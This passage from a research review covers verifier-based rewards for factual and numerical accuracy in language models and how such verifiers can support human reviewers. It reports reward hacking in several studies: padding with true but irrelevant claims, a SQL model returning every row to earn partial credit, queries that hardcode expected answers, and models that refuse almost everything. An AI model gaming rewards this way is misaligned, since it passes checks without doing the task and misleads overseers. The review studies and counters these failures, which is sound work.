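The reward also depends on how the scores for individual figures are combined. Suppose a user asks for ten obscure figures, and the model has a 60% chance of getting each one right. It could also state ten well-known figures that the user didn't ask for, each with a 95% chance of being right. The table gives the expected reward for four possible answers, assuming the verifier makes no errors. T is the number of figures in the answer and S is the number that are right.

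| Reward | One well-known figure | Ten well-known figures | Ten requested figures | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right, S/T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Number right, S | 0.95 | 9.5 | 6 | 15.5 |
| S/(1 + T) | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| S, minus 1 for each wrong figure | 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| S, minus 3 for each wrong figure | 0.8 | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| F1 score for the requested figures | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

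Rewarding the share of figures that are right encourages the model to state only those it is surest of, even if that leaves just one, while rewarding the number of right figures encourages it to add as many as it can. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an extreme example of the second effect in a different task, choosing chemistry tools. The reward credited necessary calls but did not penalize extra ones. The model made 18.3 calls per question when about 3.2 were needed, and usually reached its call limit before it could answer. Once the reward took precision into account, the model made about three calls per question.

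*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses S/(1 + T), which rises with the number of figures if the share that are correct stays the same. This prevents one-figure answers but still favours the ten well-known figures over the requested ones. The full reward therefore adds a relevance score from a language model, and optionally a bonus for detail. Amatya and colleagues found that the relevance score can be too weak to stop true but irrelevant claims from raising the reward.

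Only the reward in the last row of the table favours the answer the user wanted. Its precision is the share of stated figures that are both right and requested, and its recall is the share of requested figures that the model got right. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward of this type, a weighted version of the F1 score. Such a reward requires knowing which facts an answer should contain, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats that list as unobservable for open-ended questions. A developer training a model on statistics can often avoid this problem by writing the questions from a table of data. For example, a request for G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025 requires exactly 56 figures.

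None of these rewards stops a model from rounding more coarsely than it needs to. Under CEDAR's rounding rule, "6%" is marked correct if the true value rounds to 6%, so a model that is unsure about the decimal gets more reward by leaving it out. The rounded answer is honest but less informative, so the developer can specify the number of decimals in the question or give more credit for a more precise figure.

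### Penalties for wrong figures

The reward gives one point for a right figure, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for an omission. Stating a figure therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The developer can choose the penalty based on how reliable users need a figure to be. If they would rather have no figure than one that is less than 90% likely to be right, the penalty should be 9.

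An imperfect verifier shifts these thresholds, but often not by much. For example, a verifier might support 85% of correct claims and contradict 5%, while supporting 10% of incorrect claims and contradicting 70%. If unsettled claims receive no reward, the thresholds become about 43%, 74% and 94%.

Penalties encourage a model to say less, and a heavy one can stop it from attempting difficult questions. In the table, stating the ten requested figures earns −6 under the larger penalty, while silence earns zero. KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, and some training runs ended with the model refusing almost everything. A model can get stuck there, because if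 every answer in a group is a refusal, they all earn the same reward and GRPO has no differences to learn from.

To counter this, a developer can start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, or give credit for including the requested figures. Many of the training questions should be ones the model can answer. The reward also has to apply to untagged figures, or the model could avoid a penalty by leaving a doubtful figure untagged.

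### Unsettled claims

When wrong figures carry a penalty, the treatment of unsettled claims becomes especially important. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the model is 50% sure of a figure. If the verifier can check the figure, the expected reward for stating it is −1. If the verifier can't settle the claim, there are three simple options:

| Treatment of unsettled claims | Reward | Behaviour it encourages |
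|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 | Making claims that nobody can check |
| Ignore | 0 | Wording doubtful figures so that they can't be checked |
| Fail | −3 | Avoiding subjects that the database covers poorly |

Passing unsettled claims is the worst option in training, because they then earn more than any claim that might be contradicted. Ignoring them still makes an uncheckable figure safer than a doubtful one that the verifier can test. If the reward also includes a bonus for detail, the uncheckable figure may earn more than an omission too. Failing them removes both incentives but punishes true figures that the database lacks. With a database like Data Commons, which covered the United States far better than other countries, a model might learn to talk mostly about the United States.

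A better option is to score unsettled claims at their estimated value. If people check a random sample and find 70% of them right, the average value with a penalty of 3 for each wrong claim is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2. The estimate needs regular updates, because the model may start to put its worst guesses into claims that the verifier can't settle. The developer could also vary the score by the reason for the verdict. A model can control how clearly it words a claim but not whether the statistical office has published the 2026 figures, so it makes sense to penalize "claim ambiguous" more than "period not covered".

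The most effective counterweight is probably to train only on questions that the database can answer. Claims then usually go unsettled because the model was vague or strayed from the question, or because the verifier was faulty. The developer should also track coverage throughout training. If the reward rises while coverage falls, the model may be moving towards claims that the verifier can't check.

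## What training on factual checks has achieved

No published training run appears to have rewarded a model by checking the numbers in its prose against an official database, though one could exist in a literature this large, and AI companies keep many of their methods private. But the idea is familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "database lookup" as a reward for factual questions, alongside unit tests for code.

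The available evidence comes from training that partly resembles checking AI-generated numbers against authoritative data. Some researchers have checked free text against web pages or Wikipedia, while others have checked short numerical answers and database queries against reference answers. Most used small open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

### Checking answers against web pages

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes how researchers at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B with a checker called VeriScore. VeriScore splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each one and uses a language model to judge whether the results support it. The original program took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for training. The team cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, but the checking alone required 32 high-end graphics processors.

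The team first trained the model on the best of its own answers, then used GRPO to train it on about 4,000 questions. They tried several combinations of rewards for precision (the share of claims that VeriScore rates as supported), detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

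| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small bonus for detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
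| All three, large bonus for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision and the least popular answers, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early run, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The relevance reward mostly stopped this, but the padding returned when the team made the bonus for detail ten times larger.

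The version with precision and relevance is the team's main result. Its answers had 23% more supported claims than the original model's but fewer claims overall (39.8 instead of 45.6). An older method, which trains on pre-collected pairs of better and worse answers, reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The experiment is limited because no people checked the answers and VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final score, although it used a different language model for each.

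*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. An answer scores one if a language model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and zero otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once, which made it two to four times as fast as VeriScore. The next table compares the two rewards on Qwen3-8B.

| | Original model | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
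|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward worked mainly by getting the model to leave things out. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Based on the published percentages, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, and right answers from about 20% to 18%. Most users would probably prefer the trained model's behavior. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% compared with 20.2%), so it had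 not learned new facts.

It is a little surprising that answers didn't lose more detail under this reward, since a single error anywhere in an answer forfeits the whole point. The penalty for moving away from the original model seems to have been essential. With a weak penalty, the model got the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The reward also accepts claims that the web pages neither support nor contradict, but there is little sign that the model exploited this, since the final evaluation counted unsupported claims as wrong and their share still fell.

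Chen and colleagues also tried three other rewards, all of which lowered the quality of the answers. When the checker gave a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in the style that the checker rated highly. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the model produced true but less relevant statements. A reward based on a 50% pass mark on VeriScore was still sensitive to style.

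The scores on general tests are good partly because Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of them fell by more than 10%. Even with this rule, the AlpacaEval score fell by 23% in the run that used the VeriScore reward.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) again trained models with both rewards and found smaller benefits on a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. On Qwen3-8B, the score went from 65.6 to 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and to 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either. These results are compatible with the lower error rates, because a model that makes fewer errors but states fewer facts can end up with the same combined score. They suggest that the benefit depends on the model and on how much the reader values detail.

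Luo and colleagues got better results by using the checks to prepare training examples rather than to calculate rewards. VeriScore labelled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrote the final answer to keep only what came from reliable steps. The model then learned to imitate the labels and the rewritten answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1, and further training with a larger model as its teacher raised it to 70.6. The Qwen models' answers became 56 to 63% shorter. The model also did better on PopQA and in general chat.

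The model seems to use the labels, since its answers grew longer when the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones and shorter when they did the reverse. Because training used no reward, it did not directly encourage the model to exploit VeriScore. The model could still have learned VeriScore's mistakes from the labels, and an evaluation that uses VeriScore might not reveal them.

### Avoiding searches during training

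Searching for evidence on every claim is slow, so two groups replaced the searches with faster methods. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from the Chinese company Baidu, describes searching in advance. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones as a checklist. They also trained a small model to estimate whether a claim is true. During training, an answer earned reward for covering the checklist correctly and for making claims the small model rated as likely to be true. Scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with more than 10 for a parallel version of VeriScore.

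These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B. Precision comes from the FActScore test. Recall is the number of supported facts the model gives on a different set of questions, relative to a target of 32. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's on a third set.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | |
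| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Estimated truth only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truth alone made the model much more cautious, and its answers lost detail. The checklist restored that detail while keeping most of the gain in precision. The gain is encouraging because the reward didn't use the test's own checker. A version of the model that already followed instructions improved less, with precision rising from 61.1% to 65.0%. The checklist contains only facts that the original model could already produce, so the model can't learn new statistics from this method.

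*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CorVer, which picks two names or phrases from each sentence and counts how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. It doesn't read any evidence during training. A sentence loses 0.2 points if the count is zero and gains 0.1 if it is at least 20. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. Because the signal is so rough, the model also earns a reward when its final answer matches a reference answer.

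In tests by Fan and colleagues, training with word counts raised Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 30.3% to 37.7%. Training with the reference answers but no word counts raised it to only 32.6%, so the counts helped a lot. Accuracy rose on all five sets for each of the six models tested. Training two Qwen models took less than two hours on average, compared with about ten for the most accurate alternative. The models' answers did not get shorter. In a separate test, Llama's reasoning contained slightly more facts, and a slightly higher share of them were supported. The main side effect was that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gave familiar background information and missed the fact in question. The tests mostly covered question answering, so the effect on other abilities is less clear.

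Counting how often words appear near each other in Wikipedia would be a poor way to check statistics. "5.69%" and "6.59%" probably both appear very rarely near "Philippines", so a correct growth rate and an incorrect one would lose the same number of points.

### Company reports and tables

Training is simpler when the answer is a single number, because a program can compare the model's answer with a reference answer. Several groups have trained models this way on questions about tables in company reports.

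The gains have been modest. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen3-8B on nine financial tests, three of them numerical. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the original model lowered its average score from 71.5% to 68.4%. A better version, trained on questions with one-token answers, averaged 73.3%, but most of the improvement was on the other six tests. Compared with the original model, its numerical scores went from 72.2% to 72.1%, from 87.1% to 88.9% and from 78.8% to 80.2%. The best version, which allowed answers of up to 16 tokens, averaged 74.6%. Longer answers would have covered more kinds of question but been harder for a program to check.

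*FormaFin*, the work on debt clauses, compares training with rewards from a language model to training with rewards from a solver, a program that tests formulas mathematically. With the language model as judge, the trained model was 3.5 points less accurate, and the share of its formulas that the solver could prove equivalent to the reference was 4.9 points lower. The researchers kept the model, data and number of training steps the same, so this is good evidence for using a program where the task allows it.

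They also measured whether a rising reward meant a better model. Across 45 saved versions of the models, the reward and the score on a separate test had a correlation of 0.88. Among the versions trained by reinforcement learning, which all scored above 88%, the correlation was only 0.40, because the reward had levelled off near 0.93. A developer choosing between two good versions therefore needs a separate test.

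When the reference answers are wrong, the reward can be misleading. Zhu and Kang trained one maths model on its own mistakes and another on correct answers. The first received a 149% higher average reward but was less accurate.

These projects set their numerical tolerances very differently. *MERIT* (2026), which covers questions about images of tables, removes currency symbols and thousands separators, converts percentages to fractions, and then requires an exact match. In *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025), an exact match provides 90% of the answer's reward and correct formatting provides the other 10%. Exact matching works when the question specifies the form of the answer, but not in ordinary prose, where writers round numbers.

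*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) describes a graded reward for reading values off charts. An exact answer earns 1 point, and the reward falls smoothly to zero at an error of 2%, a limit the researchers calibrated with people. This is probably safer in training than the fixed tolerance that stalled learning for Egashira and colleagues, because a graded reward still gives the closer of two answers a higher score. But it would penalize correct rounding a little, so a number checker should apply CEDAR's rounding rule first.

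*STaR* (2025) gives partial credit if any part of the answer overlaps with the reference answer. This helps a weak model get started, but a model could also earn this credit by listing extra values.

MERIT's most useful idea for a number checker is to reward the working as well as the result. The model must cite the cells it used, and a program checks their positions and values. The program also runs the calculation and checks that every input comes from a cited cell or an earlier step. This would catch many answers that reach the right number by accident.

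*Can GRPO Boost Complex Multimodal Table Understanding?* (2025) probably comes closer to official statistics than the rest of this work. Its training data include 8,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia and government reports. But the model receives the right table with each question, so it isn't trained to choose a data series.

### Database queries

Training a model to write SQL is closer to what a number checker does, because the model has to turn words into a calculation. According to *Reward Blindness* (2026), systems such as Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1 earn a reward only if their query returns the same result as a reference query. Reasoning-SQL adds partial credit for, among other things, choosing the right tables, writing valid SQL and resembling the reference query. Graph-Reward-SQL compares the structure of the model's query with that of the reference query, without running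 either.

Partial credit led to a clear case of reward hacking in *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025). One question asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals. CodeGemma-7B wrote a query that returned all of the athlete's medals, with every city and tournament. The query earned partial credit because its output included the right city, and training reinforced this behavior. Another model, SQLCoder, didn't do this under the same reward.

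Requiring the full result to match doesn't solve the problem. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to count the customers who bought groceries in 2025 but counted orders instead. Each customer in the database had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the model earned the full reward. In a copy of the database where some customers had ordered more than once, the right answer was 12 and the model's query returned 15.

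Rai and colleagues therefore ran each query on the original database and on hidden copies with small changes, and gave the full reward only if all the results matched. Before any training, they tested this check on queries with realistic bugs and on deliberate hacks, such as writing the expected answer straight into the query. With only the original database, 29.5% of the buggy queries and 54.1% of the hacks earned the full reward. With the hidden copies added, the shares fell to 16.8% and 1.9%, and none of 2,847 correct queries failed.

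A larger database exposed more accidental matches but none of the hacks. With 150 customers instead of 50, only 7.8% of the buggy queries passed, but every query that contained the answer or fixed customer numbers still passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that a deterministic check avoids the errors of a learned reward, so the only remaining problem is answers that pass without being right. The audit by Rai and colleagues suggests that there can be many such answers.

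But the stricter reward didn't produce a better model. Rai and colleagues trained a model with 3.35 billion parameters three times under each reward and tested it on new kinds of question, using databases it had never seen. It got 9.4% of the questions right before reinforcement learning, 11.7% on average after training with one database and 8.4% after training with hidden copies. The difference between the two rewards ranged from 7.2 points in favour of the single database to 1.2 points in favour of the copies, so it could easily be due to chance. On Spider, a standard set of SQL questions, training with hidden copies did better by 1.6 points, which could also be due to chance.

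A likely reason is that the two rewards differed on only 5 to 7% of the model's attempts. A stricter verifier can't change training much if the model rarely makes the errors that the looser one misses. But the lucky matches became more common when the model trained on especially difficult questions, so it makes sense to keep measuring how often the rewards differ during training.

The gains on the single database partly held up under the independent check. In one of the three runs, Rai and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 3.3 points both when they checked the queries on one database and when they used five. In another run, accuracy on the five databases fell below its starting level. A study with only one run could have reported either result as the effect of the reward.

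### Training the verifier itself

Reinforcement learning can also improve the model that does the checking. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained two models of about 3 billion parameters each to verify claims, mostly against Wikipedia. Each model could search up to three times before giving a verdict and listing its evidence.

A correct verdict earned the model 2 points, but if the evidence supported or refuted the claim, the model also had to cite all the necessary evidence to get both points. If it cited more than half, it got 1 point. It could earn up to 1 more point for a precise list of evidence and 1 for correct formatting. Suppose a claim needs three pieces of evidence, and the model gives the right verdict in the correct format but cites only two of them and one irrelevant passage. It earns 1 point for the verdict, 0.5 for the evidence and 1 for the format, or 2.5 out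 of 4.

Without the condition on the verdict, the Qwen model cited all the necessary evidence much less often after about 60 training steps, but it still earned points for correct verdicts.

On FEVER, a well-known set of claims, Qwen2.5-3B got both the verdict and the exact evidence right in 49.1% of cases, up from 19.0%. Much of this gain came from dropping unnecessary citations. Without a penalty for extra citations, the score rose from 47.2% to 55.9%. Accuracy on verdicts alone rose from 62.8% to 69.6%. Supervised training on GPT-4o's reasoning barely helped.

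The models generally had the most trouble with false claims. On a set that includes tables as well as text, the trained Qwen model got the verdict and exact evidence right for 30.3% of the true claims but only 11.2% of the false ones. It did best on claims that the evidence couldn't settle, at 45.2%, although He and colleagues didn't require complete evidence for those.

The reward may also encourage abstention. A correct "not enough information" always earns 2 points, while a correct "supported" or "refuted" earns nothing without the evidence, so an unsure model can score higher by abstaining. He and colleagues credit the training with making the model more careful, but it is hard to separate greater care from the reward's incentive to abstain. A developer who trains a number checker this way should measure its false acceptance rate and coverage afterwards.

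### From documents to official statistics

The results on documents are good evidence that training can teach a small model to leave out doubtful claims. That should carry over to statistics, because it requires only a rough estimate of which figures the model is likely to get right. Training is much less likely to teach the model figures it hasn't seen. A model that practises on the unemployment rates of 20 countries learns almost nothing about the rate in a 21st. If the model can query a database while it answers, it might learn to write better queries, but the SQL experiments are only weak evidence of this.

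The padding and the very short answers would probably carry over too, since they come from how the reward adds up the verdicts. They should be easier to prevent with structured data, where the developer can list the figures a complete answer needs. An all-or-nothing reward may suit long tables of figures less well than prose, because one figure wrongly marked as contradicted would fail the whole answer.

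The size of the gains is the result least likely to carry over to checking numbers. The document experiments mostly report a single error rate for all claims, so a model could have improved on names and events without improving on numbers. Their checkers also used language models to compare numbers, and these can miss small errors. Ordinary code would be more reliable, and the comparison would be quick. Running a query on Rai and colleagues' hidden copies added about a thousandth of a second per attempt, compared with several seconds for VeriScore. Finding the right data series for a sentence would take longer.

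A direct test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could train a model on questions from one set of official tables and test it on others, with at least three runs for each reward. They should report both the number and the share of figures that are correct, and have people check a sample against the published tables. If the share rises while the number stays the same, the model has learned to leave out its errors, as the Qwen model did with biographies.

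## Using the verifier to support human oversight

After training, a developer can run the same verifier on a chatbot's answers to real users. The software can then block the figures that fail, flag them for the reader, or pass them to a human reviewer.

Blocking makes sense where a wrong number could do serious harm, as with drug doses. But at the error rates reconstructed from CEDAR's published scores, blocking every flagged claim would also remove about 8% of the correct ones. With a more accurate chatbot, most of the blocked claims would be correct.

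*Proof-Carrying Numbers* also mentions correcting a figure automatically, which is riskier. When DataGemma's retrieved figure disagreed with the model's, the retrieved figure was right only about 60% of the time. Even a correct replacement can make the rest of a sentence false. If a program changes 6.4% to 5.7% in "growth reached 6.4%, the highest in ten years", the part about ten years may no longer be true.

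Flagging keeps the figure on the screen and leaves the decision to the reader. It works only if the reader notices the warning and looks into it.

### Choosing what a reviewer sees

An organisation can use the verifier to decide which claims its reviewers check. With CEDAR, a reviewer who reads only the flagged claims reads 72 of 392 (18%) and can find 43 of the 48 errors. A reviewer who reads 72 claims picked at random would find about nine errors. At three minutes per claim, checking the flagged claims takes 3.6 hours, compared with almost 20 hours for all 392.

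The other five errors are among the 320 claims that CEDAR accepted, which this reviewer never sees. Five errors may be tolerable, but the reviewer can't tell that there are only five. If a column in the database changed its units and CEDAR started to accept 40 wrong claims, the list of flagged claims could look much the same, or even get shorter, which the reviewer could mistake for an improvement.

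Reading a random sample of the accepted claims as well can reveal the problem. If 40 of the 320 accepted claims are wrong, a sample of 60 will contain seven or eight errors on average, and almost certainly at least one. If only five are wrong, the sample has about a 35% chance of containing none. Even when the reviewer finds no errors in the sample, as many as 14 of the 320 claims could still plausibly be wrong. The sample brings the reviewer's work to 132 claims, or 6.6 hours, which is a third of a full review.

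It is best to mix the sampled claims into the same list and hide the verdicts. Otherwise reviewers know that the verifier objected to every claim on the list, and may simply agree. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the claims they check. If they recognise only 80%, they will find about 34 of the 48.

Reviewers could instead read the claims the checker is least confident about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed. People rated the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the checker alone to 89.3%.

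Selecting sentences for human review by the checker's confidence misses many of its errors. The same figures imply that the checker misjudged about 236 sentences, of which only about 111 were among the 280 that people rated. The rest, more than half, were sentences where its confidence was fairly high, so no person would see them.

The gain may not carry over to other tasks either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of human help on tasks such as spotting deception and checking facts. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human and AI answers was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better of the two. A mismatch with an official table is probably a better reason to call in a reviewer than a model's low confidence in its answer.

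### Scrutinizer and Aletheia

Two older systems show how software can help people check numbers. *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool built for the International Energy Agency, whose annual report ran to 661 pages. The agency had three people check each statistical claim independently, which took a team months.

For each claim, Scrutinizer suggested the table, row, year and formula, and a human checker confirmed or corrected the suggestions. The tool then ran the resulting query, and the checker decided whether the claim was right. Each answer also served as training data, so Scrutinizer ordered the claims to balance those that were quick to check against those that would improve its later suggestions.

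In a test with seven of the agency's experts, those who worked by hand checked an average of 7 claims in 20 minutes, and those with Scrutinizer checked 23. On claims of similar complexity, the tool cut the time by a little more than half, which is probably the better measure of the time it saves. Experts using the tool rejected a few correct claims but didn't accept any wrong ones. A majority vote of three checkers was right every time, with or without the tool. A simulation estimated that a team of three would need 1.7 weeks to check the whole report with the tool, compared with 4.1 weeks by hand.

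These results are encouraging, but the test was small, with seven people and 40 claims. Scrutinizer also involved a person in every claim, so the problem of unreviewed errors did not arise.

*The Data Says Otherwise* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype called Aletheia. A user loads an article and a dataset, and OpenAI's GPT models turn each claim into a structured description of the data it needs. The program marks each claim by colour as accurate, inaccurate or unverifiable and shows the relevant data in a table or chart. It also lists the filters it applied, which the user can change. For example, if an article ranks a basketball player "among all centers" but the program ranked the player among all players, the user can add the missing filter and run the check again.

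On 400 test claims generated from templates, GPT-4 produced a completely correct description 89.5% of the time, but only 45% of the time for proportions. Twenty people then judged claims using the evidence. They averaged 7.9 seconds with charts and 15.0 seconds with tables, and were right about 90% of the time with either. *The Data Says Otherwise* doesn't compare this with checking by hand, so the time Aletheia saves is unknown. Nearly all the participants said seeing the filters made them more confident in the evidence. Reviewers can also use the filters to spot a wrong region or year, so any number checker should display them.

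### Evidence helps more than verdicts

More recent studies suggest that showing people an AI's opinion can make them worse at catching its errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs, and one had an explanation written by another AI. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

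| Help given | Time per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% |

The explanations saved the most time, but people who read them accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those who had the article. The gap in overall accuracy was smaller, at 81% with explanations and 86% with the article, because most of the answers were right. The comparison is a little unfair to AI help because the researchers had told the second AI to justify the answer, although its explanations sometimes disputed the answer anyway. An explanation from a checker that looks for errors would probably do less harm.

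Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern on sentences their checker was unsure about. Showing individual raters search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and did not make them less accurate when the checker's verdict was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The benefit of the search results and quotations disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice.

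In the tests by Shi and colleagues, groups of three unassisted people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When people could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, the share fell to 20.6%. The researchers didn't design this as a controlled comparison, but the drop is large and agrees with the other two studies.

A reviewer should see the claim, the table row, the definition of the series and the filters. The program can show its verdict after the reviewer has decided. This will take longer than confirming a verdict, but a reviewer who only confirms verdicts adds little to the check.

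### What readers make of a check mark

Ordinary readers see only the marks and seem to rely on them heavily. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 81 people rate short texts from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual).

| What readers saw | True texts | Fabricated texts |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| A count such as "5/5 claims verified" | 8.08 | 3.93 |

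Without a label, people couldn't tell the true texts from the fabricated ones. The counts helped a great deal, but the researchers had set them by hand so that they were always right. The automatic score meant to supply the counts was barely better than chance when the researchers tested it on 200 answers. The study didn't test wrong counts, but if readers trust them as much as right ones, such a score would often mislead them.

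Research on citations suggests that readers seldom check the evidence offered for an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave 303 people chatbot answers with or without citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust further. They checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that users of a site for comparing AI search tools favoured irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. However, *SciArena* (2025) reports that users of a similar site for questions about scientific literature preferred citations that supported the text. Careful readers may well also make better use of the verifier's marks on numbers.

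Check marks on correct numbers seem likely to make readers trust an unsupported conclusion in the same paragraph, given how little checking people do. *Proof-Carrying Numbers* warns of this risk, but no published study appears to have tested it. A developer can reduce the risk by putting the mark on the number rather than on the sentence or the answer, and by wording it narrowly, such as "Matches World Bank table, March 2026" instead of "verified".

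A verification mark can also stay in place after the checking behind it has become cursory, for instance because the volume of material has grown. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials in a university course, found that students relied on an "expert-verified" label instead of checking the material themselves, partly because they knew the tutor who had checked it. The study recommends recording who checked what, and when. For software, the record should also include the date of the last audit.

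### Correct numbers in misleading claims

Fu and colleagues treat as separate questions whether a claim is clear, whether it agrees with the data and whether its reasoning is sound. Like most number checkers, Aletheia tests only agreement with the data, so an answer can pass every check and still mislead because it is unclear or poorly reasoned.

The choice of a starting year is a common way to do this. Suppose unemployment in 2025 was 5.5%, and a chatbot writes that it "has fallen by 2.5 points since 2020". These are invented rates for earlier years:

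| Starting year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 6.0% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Change by 2025, in points | +0.5 | −2.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

The claim is correct, but three of the six starting years would show a rise. A program could catch this by calculating the change from every recent year and warning the reader when the direction depends on the starting year. There may be a good reason to start in 2020, such as a change of government, so the warning should be a note rather than a verdict of "contradicted".

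Selective reporting is harder to detect because the problem is what the answer omits. If a company has ten divisions and sales rose in only three, an answer that reports only those three will get three check marks. To catch this, a program would need a list of what a fair answer should include, which is feasible for a standard company summary but not for most questions.

Checking a number against a table doesn't show what caused it to change. "Employment fell by 2% after the minimum wage rose in January" may be accurate even if employment falls by 2% every January. Comparing it with earlier years would reveal the seasonal pattern, but ruling out other causes takes a proper study. Other conclusions drawn from accurate numbers can also be wrong or unsupported, as roughly one in four were in DataGemma's answers.

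The evidence for having another language model review the reasoning is discouraging. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed statistical claims for problems and criticised every valid claim, so a reviewer could not use their objections to tell valid claims from flawed ones. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) reports that every model tested was poor at spotting cherry-picked data in line charts and unsuitable averages or totals in several kinds of chart. Stronger late-2026 models may do better, but a developer should measure how often they object to sound reasoning before relying on them.

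### The case for and against

An official figure is valuable as evidence from outside the model because language models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the common practice of having one model judge another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed even more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors can change the conclusions researchers draw from a panel of AI judges.

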